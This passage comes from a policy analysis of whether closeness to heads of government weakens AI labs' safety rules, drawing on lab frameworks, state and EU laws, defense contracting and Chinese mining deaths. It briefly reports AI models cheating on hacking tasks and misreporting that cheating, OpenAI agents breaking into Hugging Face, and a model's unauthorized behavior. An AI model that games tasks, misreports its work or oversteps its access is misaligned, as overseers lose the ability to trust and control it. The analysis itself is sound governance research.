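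There is a case for putting one person in charge of both the lab and national security. Unlike an ordinary company's chairman, Tahnoon is responsible for the country's safety, so he has a reason to count damage to the whole UAE, which would raise *L* in the inequality. He can also order a pause without fearing that a domestic rival will overtake him. But he has less reason to count damage abroad, where most of the people a dangerous model could harm live. If he misjudges a risk, the president is the only person in Abu Dhabi who can overrule him.

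### Who stood between the leader and the lab

| | Britain | France | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body outside the lab | AI Security Institute | The European Commission's AI Office | None at home with a separate chain of command; the US Commerce Department for chips |
| Whom it answers to | The British government | The European Commission | The US president |
| What it can do to a lab | Test a model if the lab agrees | Demand information, test models, restrict sales and seek fines | Refuse or withdraw chips |

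The EU's AI Office comes closest to a body with its own staff and powers. Macron can lobby it, but he can't dismiss its director or cancel a fine. It has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since August 2026, so Mistral's signature on the EU's code of practice is better evidence than any record of enforcement.

Britain's institute has the expertise but depends on goodwill from the labs, and it is closer to the prime minister than to Parliament. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director that September because its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Closeness to Downing Street helped the institute recover its access to American models in October. That closeness would be less helpful if a prime minister wanted a company about to invest in Britain to be able to release a model quietly.

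These three cases can't isolate the effect of an independent body, because the labs also differ. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the strongest models in the world, while Mistral and G42 do not, and a lab can accept a rule more easily when it rarely applies to that lab. Comparing Mistral's two promises avoids this problem because the lab is the same. Mistral missed the Seoul deadline, which nobody enforced, and signed up to a similar duty five months later, when a regulator was about to gain the power to fine it.

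The main practical objection to giving Britain's institute legal powers is that they may slow the arrival of new models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of model releases in the EU and 7 percent in Britain, compared with the United States. Britain had no AI law at the time, so its 7 percent must have had other causes. If the same causes operate in the EU, the AI Act and Europe's other stricter rules account for only about 4 of the 11 percentage points.

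## Whether American labs' own safety rules weakened as access grew

Four of the five main American labs loosened an important safety rule after Trump returned to office in January 2025, as one would expect if closeness to a president makes labs less careful. But Anthropic dropped its best-known promise while it was losing access, and it and OpenAI took their most burdensome precautions in late 2026, around the time their leaders were meeting Trump. The table omits the Accord, which all five labs signed.

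| Lab | Main forms of access | Looser rules | Stricter rules or conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pentagon contract, July 2025 to February 2026; Amodei's dinner with Trump, September 2026 | February 24, 2026: dropped its pledge to pause | November 2026: delayed training its next model |
| OpenAI | Stargate announcement, January 2025; Pentagon contract, July 2025 | April 15, 2025: allowed itself to adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without them | September 2026: paused training and held back a finished model |
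| Google DeepMind | Pentagon contract, July 2025; Sergey Brin on the president's council, 2026 | February 4, 2025: removed its pledge against weapons; by June 2026: weakened its pause pledge | September 2025: extended its framework to manipulation and misalignment |
| Meta | White House dinner, September 2025; Zuckerberg on the president's council, 2026 | By June 2026: weakened its pause pledge | February 2025: published its first framework; by June 2026: added provisions on loss of control |
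| xAI | Musk's government post, January to May 2025; Pentagon contract, July 2025 | None known | August 2025: published its first full framework |

The changes dated "by June 2026" come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which graded nine companies. Its reviewers found that every lab in the table except xAI had weakened or dropped a pledge to pause unilaterally when a model neared a danger threshold.

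Musk had the closest access of anyone because he ran a cost-cutting office inside the government until May 2025. His lab, xAI, has no record of loosening its safety rules, but it had few to loosen. It had only a draft framework in February 2025 and missed its own May deadline for finishing it.

### Google and weapons

In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project, Google ruled out using its AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both pledges two weeks after Trump's second inauguration. Two executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on aims that included national security.

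This explanation fits the idea that access weakens rules, and Google won its Pentagon contract five months later. But two rivals had already loosened their limits on military use while Biden was president. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to US defense agencies that November. Google would have had a commercial reason to follow them whoever won the election.

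### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Under the April 2025 version, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking steps to reduce the danger. This change is smaller than it sounds because the old limit already applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI also dropped mass manipulation from the dangers it tests for under the framework, choosing to address it through its terms of service instead.

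The clause about rivals was a larger change. According to The Decoder, it lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't increase. OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment.

The inequality shows why a lab would want this clause. Once a rival sells a model that can guide a cyberattack, withholding a similar model prevents fewer attacks, so *a* falls. Withholding it also gives customers a reason to leave, so *d* rises. Both changes make caution less attractive. But OpenAI decides for itself whether overall risk has increased, and a second lab with the same clause could cite OpenAI's adjustment to justify its own.

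OpenAI adopted the clause less than three months after Altman stood beside Trump to announce Stargate. No public evidence connects the two events, and Anthropic already had a similar clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that a footnote in the second version of Anthropic's framework let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic published that version in October 2024, before Trump won the election.

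### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the first safety framework from any lab. It set safeguards for each level of dangerous capability, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 dropped that promise in February 2026.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the reason. It says that if Anthropic paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

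Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both of which concern a "highly capable" model, such as one that could replace its entire research staff:

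- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If all its competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

In both situations *d* is close to zero, because a lab with a clear lead can wait without falling behind and a lab with careful rivals has less to fear from them. The old pledge was most valuable when waiting would make Anthropic lose its position, and the new policy does not cover that case.

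Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the change at first. They thought a real pause would have been a credible warning and would have drawn more attention than a report in which a lab acknowledges that the risks are too high but defends a release anyway. They also feared that other labs would use the change as an excuse. They came to see it more favorably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

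Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and a list of safety goals. It has kept up both so far. It published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and in October it said that its own system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards had met a goal due in January 2027. But Anthropic sets the goals and mostly assesses its own performance. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its board, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports.

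### The same day as the Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety policy on February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. The timing made it look as though the company had given in to pressure. An Anthropic spokeswoman said the two events were unrelated, and Duffy and Eadicicco, in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, described the change as a response to competition.

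The dates support her about the meeting itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal set under the new policy on February 19, five days before the meeting, and Anthropic's board had to approve a complete rewrite of the framework. But the Pentagon had been asking for "all lawful uses" since the previous fall, so the dates don't rule out some influence from the wider dispute.

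The content of the change is better evidence. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to drop its bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, which were in its usage policy, a separate document from the one containing the pause pledge. Giving up the pledge did nothing to meet his demand, which Amodei publicly refused two days later. According to SouthGATV's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, also thought the change came from confidence in the product rather than military pressure.

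The dispute could still have had an indirect effect, because a company about to lose government business might want more freedom to compete for other customers. That would be an effect of losing access, though, and the Pentagon contract was a tiny part of Anthropic's revenue.

### Stricter conduct in late 2026

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced that a coming model, Astra, might reach "Critical" for hacking, the highest level of danger in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that it had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

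OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Revising safety rules just as a model reaches their top threshold invites suspicion. A Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July also raised suspicion, though OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). But OpenAI also added monitoring that increased its computing needs by about 20 percent. That is a substantial commitment, because OpenAI could have used the computing power to train models or serve customers.

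In the week before the Accord, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. Then, on September 28, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

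OpenAI probably didn't do this to impress Trump. The Wall Street Journal broke the story before OpenAI announced it, and Trump had spent the previous two weeks dismissing calls to slow down.

Anthropic's delay is even harder to attribute to Trump. Semafor reported that in February Amodei and Hassabis both suggested that no lab could slow down alone without regulators' help. By November Anthropic was slowing down on its own, and it said it might wait beyond January if its security and alignment work was not good enough. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

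Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent after the delay was announced. Investors evidently didn't think the delay would hurt the company much, although rumors that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may also have affected the price. If investors reward such delays, they give labs a reason to be cautious that doesn't depend on who is president.

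Anthropic also faced criticism. Days before its shares began trading, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe lab. On the first day of trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters.

Nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it delayed a model. A lab can act more strictly even as it loosens its written rules, so counting rule changes may be a poor way to measure safety. Written rules still matter because outsiders can see when a lab breaks a promise, whereas they may not notice if Anthropic skips the next voluntary delay.

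### Outside scores

The Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade the companies on 37 indicators, from testing to whistleblower protection. Anthropic came first with a C+ and a score of 2.66 out of 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta came fourth, and xAI came seventh with an F and a score of 0.65.

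Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models cheat on hacking tasks that have clear rules. All five models tried to cheat. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's three did so in 11 to 14 percent of runs and Anthropic's two in 8 to 9 percent. AISI also found that asking models whether they had cheated was unreliable, since they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

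The index scores companies on their practices and disclosures, while AISI's test measures how their models behave. A lab could do well on one and badly on the other, for example if it had excellent whistleblower rules but a model that cheats. Anthropic did better than OpenAI on both, but AISI's test included no models from Google, Meta or xAI, so only the index ranks all five labs.

### How little five labs can prove

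One could rank the labs from most to least access, rank them again from worst to best safety practices, and calculate the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if they are reversed. A positive correlation in the table below therefore means that labs with more access tend to have worse safety practices. Both access rankings are defensible for mid-2026, when the index appeared. Ranking A puts Musk first because he had held a government post. Ranking B puts OpenAI first because of Stargate and places Musk lower because of his public quarrel with Trump in 2025.

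| Lab | Index order (1 = safest) | Access ranking A (1 = least) | Access ranking B (1 = least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| **Correlation with the index** | | **0.9** | **0.1** |

The correlation is almost perfect, at 0.9, with one ranking and close to zero with the other. With five labs, even 0.9 fails the usual statistical test, and only a perfect correlation would pass. The test requires that chance alone would produce so strong a result less than 5 percent of the time. Five labs can be arranged in 120 orders. One matches the index perfectly and one reverses it, so chance gives a perfect correlation in either direction 2 times in 120, or 1.7 percent. Another eight orders are one swap of neighbors away from those two, so chance gives a correlation of at least 0.9 in either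 direction 10 times in 120, or 8.3 percent.

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that access was the cause. The institute's first index, in late 2024, already ranked Anthropic highest and xAI and Meta lowest of these five, before Trump's second term began. The index's reviewers also treated the labs' turn to military work as a risk, so a Pentagon contract, which is one form of access, could itself lower a lab's grade.

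Changes in rank over time are more informative, but they are mixed. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while Zuckerberg joined the president's council, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The index's evidence also ends on June 3, 2026, so it doesn't cover the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Promises made without a president

A better comparison is with what the same labs promised when no head of state or government had asked them to, and the closest available cases are California, New York and the European Union. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year before the Accord. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, within days of Trump's order against state AI laws.

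| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Open for signing since summer 2025; fines possible under the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Position of the five labs | Binds all five; Anthropic endorsed the bill | Binds all five; OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed; xAI signed only the safety chapter; Meta refused |
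| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Assess severe risks before release, and proceed only if they are acceptable |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

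According to the Future of Life Institute, all five labs published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, including Meta and xAI, which had previously done the least. The laws therefore seem to have improved the labs' written rules regardless of each lab's access to Trump. The institute's reviewers still found that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

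SB 53 leaves most of those choices to the lab. A lab can even weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore couldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also keeps a separate framework for its legal duties, which makes it easier to change the voluntary one.

The EU code comes closer to requiring labs to pause. A lab that signs it must decide in advance what level of severe risk is acceptable and must not proceed above that level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all accepted these terms by August 2025, so a version of the requirement still applied to them after they weakened their own pledges. Each lab sets its own level, though the European Commission can question it.

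Meta's refusal to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the best evidence here that access had an effect. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The US government had urged the Commission to abandon the code a few months earlier, so Meta could hope for its support. But OpenAI and Google had access to the same president, and they signed. Meta must also still comply with the Act, and by refusing to sign it gave up only the simplest way to show that it does.

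The fines differ greatly in size. At its August 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes, while 3 percent of its annual revenue would be almost $2 billion. A California fine would matter mainly for the bad publicity. Congress could also override the state laws. Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further.

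These rules are also subject to political influence, because labs lobby governors and the Commission. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits, after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. California's SB 53 doesn't require these audits. The Accord goes further on audits, since all five labs have agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. But missing that deadline carries no fine, while California can fine a lab that breaks its own published framework.

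## What defense contracting shows about suppliers and safety

Many defense contractors have sold mainly to one powerful customer for decades, and investigators and courts have examined their accidents in detail. Their record helps show what long dependence on a government does to a company's caution, which five AI labs with a short history can't show. In 1986, Morton Thiokol gave in to NASA, which wanted to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and seven astronauts died. The US Navy had just as much power over its shipyards, but it almost stopped losing submarines to accidents after 1963. One important difference was that the Navy gave the final say on safety to people who were not responsible for the schedule.

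### One buyer and few suppliers

An American company that builds nuclear submarines can sell them only to the Navy, unless the government lets it sell to an ally, so it might not survive losing the Navy's business. Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony. The government is also a huge customer outside defense. *Political Influence and Government Investment* (Brogaard, Denes and Duchin, 2016) reports that the government was the private sector's largest customer in every year from 2001 to 2010, between 3.7 and 5.5 times as large as the next.

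Only two American shipyards build nuclear submarines, so the Navy can't easily take its business elsewhere after an accident. A careless supplier therefore has less reason to fear losing its customer than it would in an ordinary market. It also has less reason to fear exposure, because journalists, insurers and rival engineers may never see a classified design.

Many government contracts repay the supplier's costs and add a fee, which can be good for safety. If the customer pays for an extra month of testing and no rival can take the sale in the meantime, the cost of the effort in the inequality falls from 20 in the starting case toward zero. But in some of these contracts, officials set part of the fee after judging the supplier's performance. If they care most about the delivery date, a cautious supplier may lose money and has no other customer to turn to.

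### Who pays for an accident

In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court set the rule on when a military supplier has to pay for a dangerous design. In April 1983, a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch opened outward, which made it useless underwater, and that other equipment obstructed the handle. A jury awarded him $725,000.

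By five votes to four, the justices held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about any dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that military design can involve trading safety against combat effectiveness, and that the government should make that choice. If juries could hold suppliers liable for it, suppliers would raise their prices and the government would end up paying. The first two conditions limit this protection to features that a government official considered. An official who orders stock helicopters by model number hasn't chosen the hatch design, so the manufacturer remains liable for it.

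Under the third condition in *Boyle*, a supplier that hides a known danger loses its protection. Without that condition, suppliers would have a reason to keep quiet, because reporting a danger might lose them the contract and hiding it would carry no penalty.

But the condition covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so a supplier that tests less has less to disclose. Justice William Brennan objected in his dissent that a supplier would be protected even from liability for a blatant defect if it had missed the defect. He added that the government's approval might be no more than a "rubber stamp" from an officer who lacked the expertise to find the problem. Scalia considered a stricter rule, under which a supplier that helped design the equipment would have had to warn of its risks and point out alternatives. He rejected it partly because it would have put suppliers at risk unless they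 identified every defect, though that risk would also have given them a reason to look for defects.

In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that the *Boyle* defense has limits. In 2016 a Taliban operative working for the contractor Fluor set off a suicide bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people. The Army had approved his hiring despite knowing of his past with the Taliban, but it blamed the attack mainly on Fluor's poor supervision. Winston Hencely, a soldier disabled by the bombing, sued the company. The justices held 6–3 that *Boyle* did not block his lawsuit, because it protects a contractor only for doing what it was told to do, and Fluor had allegedly violated the government's instructions.

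The government can also agree to pay for accidents itself, which is called indemnity. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984) is the standard clause for risks that a contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear". It covers claims for death, injury and property damage that the supplier's insurance doesn't pay. The supplier still pays its insurance deductible and bears its own lost profits. Contracts include the clause only if an official decides the supplier should have this protection.

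The clause's exception for misconduct is narrow. If a supplier's top managers cause an accident willfully or in bad faith, the government no longer covers damage to the supplier's property or the government's own claims against the supplier. The government can still pay outsiders' claims, which protects innocent victims but also the company. Although the supplier must report claims promptly, the clause itself does not require it to warn of dangers beforehand.

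The effect of both protections is easiest to see with the numbers from the starting case. Suppose that 200 of the supplier's loss of 300 consists of claims by injured people, and the other 100 is lost business. Leaving insurance aside, the three arrangements divide the loss as follows:

| Arrangement | Injured people bear | Government bears | Supplier bears (*L*) | Supplier's gain from the safety effort (0.08 × *L*) |
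|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | 0 | 0 | 300 | 24 |
| *Boyle* shield | 200 | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Indemnity | 0 | 200 | 100 | 8 |

Either protection cuts the gain from 24 to 8. If the customer pays for the safety work, even a protected supplier will do it, because it still gains 8. But if the customer is in a hurry and the supplier expects to lose 10 by annoying it, a fully liable supplier would still do the work and a protected one would not. Liability therefore matters most when a customer is pressing its supplier to hurry. Indemnity at least gives the government a financial reason to inspect the work, because it would have to pay the 200.

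### Challenger

NASA is a civilian agency, but it had the same kind of power over Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments. From December 1982, NASA listed the O-rings as parts that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after an inspection found damage to a seal, NASA restricted further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, then waived the restriction six times in a row. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the senior officials who approved Challenger's flight did not know about the restriction or the waivers.

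On January 27, 1986, the day before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the forecast for launch time in Florida was about 26 degrees Fahrenheit, far colder than the conditions they had data for. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, asked for "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

Thiokol raised the problem with NASA on a conference call at 5:45 p.m. and said it thought the launch should wait. Judson Lovingood, a manager at Marshall, understood this as a recommendation to delay and thought NASA's shuttle program manager should be told. His colleague Stanley Reinartz thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into, and decided not to tell the program manager.

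On a second call that evening, Thiokol recommended in writing that NASA not launch below 53 degrees. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, had agreed with his engineers but reversed himself under pressure from NASA and his own management, as the Online Ethics Center recounts. The company approved the launch over its engineers' continued objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing everyone on board.

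The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer. It also thought NASA would very probably have postponed the launch if the officials in charge had known all the facts. NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarizes the commission's view that the accident resulted mainly from poor communication and management at Marshall, on the customer's side.

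Pressure from NASA explains Thiokol's conduct on the night before the launch better than it explains the company's conduct in the preceding years. Early tests had revealed a serious flaw in the joint, but Thiokol rejected their implications, and both Thiokol and NASA eventually treated the flaw as an acceptable risk. On January 9, when nobody was arguing about cold weather, Thiokol certified the boosters as ready without mentioning the O-rings. A company with many customers could have become just as complacent, but it would have had less to lose by refusing one of them the night before a launch.

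The third condition in *Boyle* might not have helped, even if it had existed then. Thiokol's engineers warned NASA, but the managers who heard the warning did not tell the officials in charge. A duty to inform the government works only if the information reaches someone who can stop the launch and has a reason to do so.

### Thresher and SUBSAFE

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the northeastern United States with 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best explanation in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full water pressure. During its last shipyard stay, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic technique, on the condition that the tests did not delay the submarine. Fourteen percent of the tested joints were substandard,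 which suggests that the whole submarine had more than 400 bad joints.

At least one joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then caused short circuits that shut down the reactor, and ice blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine to the surface. The Navy had evidence of a widespread defect before the dive, but it did not hold the submarine back to test the other joints.

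Less than two months later, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a safety program meant only to keep water out of a submarine and make sure it can surface after an accident. Other programs deal with fires, weapons and reactors.

Before a submarine can begin sea trials, the Navy must certify its design, materials, construction and testing. Certification depends on written evidence, such as test results and forms signed by the people who did the work. Without it, the Navy can't certify the work, however well someone did it. The Naval Sea Systems Command, which runs the certification program, says its records can trace a metal part to the quarry its material came from. Auditors inspect a sample of the work on each submarine and examine the organizations involved, including private shipyards and the command's own headquarters.

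The command divides responsibility for these decisions among three independent parts. Program managers handle cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the engineering standards and decides on exceptions, and a safety office runs the audits. A program manager who is running late can't relax a standard to catch up. At NASA, by contrast, Mulloy managed the booster project and could also waive the launch restriction on the boosters.

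The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. In the 40 years from then until Sullivan testified, it lost only Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 people aboard and did not have SUBSAFE certification. At the earlier rate, it would have lost about 13. The drop is very unlikely to be luck, but SUBSAFE probably doesn't account for all of it. The earlier period included primitive submarines and two world wars, when the Navy was training crews and building boats in a hurry.

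Sullivan was in charge of SUBSAFE's technical requirements, so he had an interest in presenting the program well, but he also described its failures. After two decades without a major accident, even this successful program needed outside pressure. In the mid-1980s reviewers found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy had set up the independent safety office in September 1985, and the Challenger disaster a few months later gave its reviews more urgency.

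SUBSAFE succeeded partly because the Navy is the only buyer. It writes the requirements into its contracts, so a careful shipyard doesn't lose work to a careless one. American AI labs asked Trump for this kind of coordination and did not get it. The Navy also had a strong reason to want safe submarines, because its own sailors would die in an accident. Many of the contractors' designers and senior managers join sea trials, so they share a physical risk that an indemnity clause can't remove.

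### Political influence on contracts

SUBSAFE depends on close monitoring, and there is some evidence that companies with political connections are monitored less closely. In a 2016 working paper, Brogaard, Denes and Duchin examined 82,771 federal contracts that went to 931 companies between 2001 and 2010. Each contract was worth at least $1 million, and together they were worth $1 trillion.

Simply comparing companies with and without connections would be misleading, since large companies tend to have both more connections and more contracts. The economists therefore looked at donations to candidates in close elections. For each company, they counted the candidates it had supported who narrowly won and subtracted those who narrowly lost. Chance plays a large part in close races, so companies with lucky candidates should otherwise resemble those with unlucky ones. One additional winner had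 these average effects:

| Outcome | Effect of one more winning candidate |
|---|---|
| Company receives a contract | 2.0% more likely |
| Value of the contract at signing | $11.7 million higher |
| Value increases after signing | 1.9% more likely |
| Deadline moves back after signing | 2.7% more likely |
| Contract has weaker monitoring | 2.1% more likely |
| Contract has weaker performance incentives | 1.6% more likely |

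Most of these effects were small, but they were 2.9 to 7 times larger when the winner sat on a congressional committee with a key role in government spending. Among connected companies with contracts, those with weaker monitoring and incentives later performed worse and produced fewer patents.

The published version, *Political Influence and the Renegotiation of Government Contracts* (Brogaard, Denes and colleagues, 2021), instead examined what happened after local politicians suddenly died or resigned, which can cut a company's connection through no action of its own. The results suggest that connected companies bid low to win contracts and then negotiate more money, later deadlines and different incentives. Renegotiation alone doesn't prove favoritism. *Contractual Rigidity and Political Contestability* (Beuve, Moszoro and Spiller, 2021) found that renegotiation is more common in public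 contracts than in comparable private ones because public contracts are more rigid. But rigidity doesn't explain why connected companies would get better results from renegotiating.

This research measures contract terms and business performance, not accidents. A later deadline could make a product safer by giving engineers more time. Weaker monitoring is more worrying, but the data can't show whether it led to injuries. The 2016 data also leave out classified contracts, where outsiders are least able to spot a problem. A donation to a member of Congress is also a much weaker connection than direct, private access to the president.

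### How far AI labs resemble defense contractors

AI labs depend on the government much less than a submarine builder does. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was a tiny part of its revenue, so the company could refuse its customer's demands without risking much income, whereas Thiokol's managers gave in to theirs. The government had more power over Anthropic through its ability to restrict the company's sales to other customers. In this respect a lab is more like Boeing, which sells to both airlines and the military. A lab could become more dependent on the government if government contracts replaced private investment.

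The Navy also knew much more about the submarines it was buying than the Pentagon knows about AI models. It could write a standard for a pipe joint, test the joint with ultrasound and demand proof that a worker had installed it correctly. The Pentagon can test an AI model too, but there is no equivalent proof that the model will behave safely. The lab knows more than the Pentagon about how it trained the model and what went wrong in the process. Disclosure by the supplier therefore matters even more for AI than it did for submarines.

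*Boyle* would probably give labs little protection when they sell the government a standard commercial model, because the sale resembles an order for a stock helicopter. In Scalia's other example, the government specifies how much cooling an air conditioner must provide but not how to build it, so the manufacturer can meet the contract and still include a safety feature that state law requires. A contract that specifies what an AI agent should do, but not how to train it, looks similar. A lab would have a better defense if the Pentagon had ordered it to remove a particular safeguard and someone then sued over its absence, though the lab would still have to show that it had disclosed the dangers it knew about.

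Labs discover many of those dangers only by testing for them. A lab that doesn't test whether its model can break out of a secure environment has no result to disclose. A duty to disclose known dangers would therefore work better alongside a duty to test. SUBSAFE includes both duties, since a shipyard can't produce the evidence for certification without doing the tests.

An AI accident may also harm people who have nothing to do with the buyer, as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. A defense ministry has good reason to insist that a model not endanger its own soldiers, but less reason to pay for precautions that mainly protect other people. If the government indemnified a lab for such accidents, it would cover the damages, but the lab would have less reason to prevent them.

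The most useful part of SUBSAFE for AI may be that it separates safety from the schedule. Under the Accord, the auditors answer to the lab, and no release has to wait for their approval. A closer equivalent to SUBSAFE would let an outside body with no interest in the release date withhold approval until it had seen the evidence. The government could start by requiring this for every model it buys. The checks could also protect other customers if a lab used the same underlying model for its commercial products. But unlike a submarine builder, a lab that disliked the requirement could give up the government's business and sell the model to everyone else.

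## What national champions and politically connected firms show about safety

A company can benefit from being close to the government without selling to it. Inspectors check mines, factories and aircraft makers, and a manager who knows the inspectors' superiors may be able to keep the inspectors away. A national champion, a company that a government backs as its country's leading company in an industry, may be too important for an inspector to stop. Nobody can yet measure how closeness to government affects accidents at AI labs, but researchers have counted deaths in other industries.

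### Deaths at connected companies in China

*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) covers more than 270 publicly traded Chinese companies in dangerous industries, such as coal mining, chemicals and construction, from 2008 to 2013. It counts 1,332 worker deaths, found in company reports, government records and, in a few cases, newspapers.

The study counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of the city where it was based, or a provincial or national official of at least that rank. More than 90 percent of these executives came from city governments, so the study is mostly about local connections rather than access to a head of state.

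| | Connected | Unconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 workers each year | 0.084 | 0.024 |
| Chance of a reported safety violation in a year without deaths | 0% | 4.6% |
| Chance of a reported safety violation in a year with deaths | 16% | 15.8% |
| Change in the death rate after officials' promotions came to depend on safety | −86% | −30% |

The worker death rate at politically connected companies was 3.5 times that at unconnected ones, but the connected companies were also larger and more often state-owned. After adjusting for such differences, Fisman and Wang still found two to three times as many deaths per worker at connected companies.

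They also compared each company with itself over time. If a company hires a former vice-mayor in one year and loses him in another, its connection changes while its industry and location stay the same. Deaths were higher in the connected years, by about the same amount as in the comparison between companies. The researchers recorded connections at the end of the previous year, so the executive was in place before any accident they linked to him.

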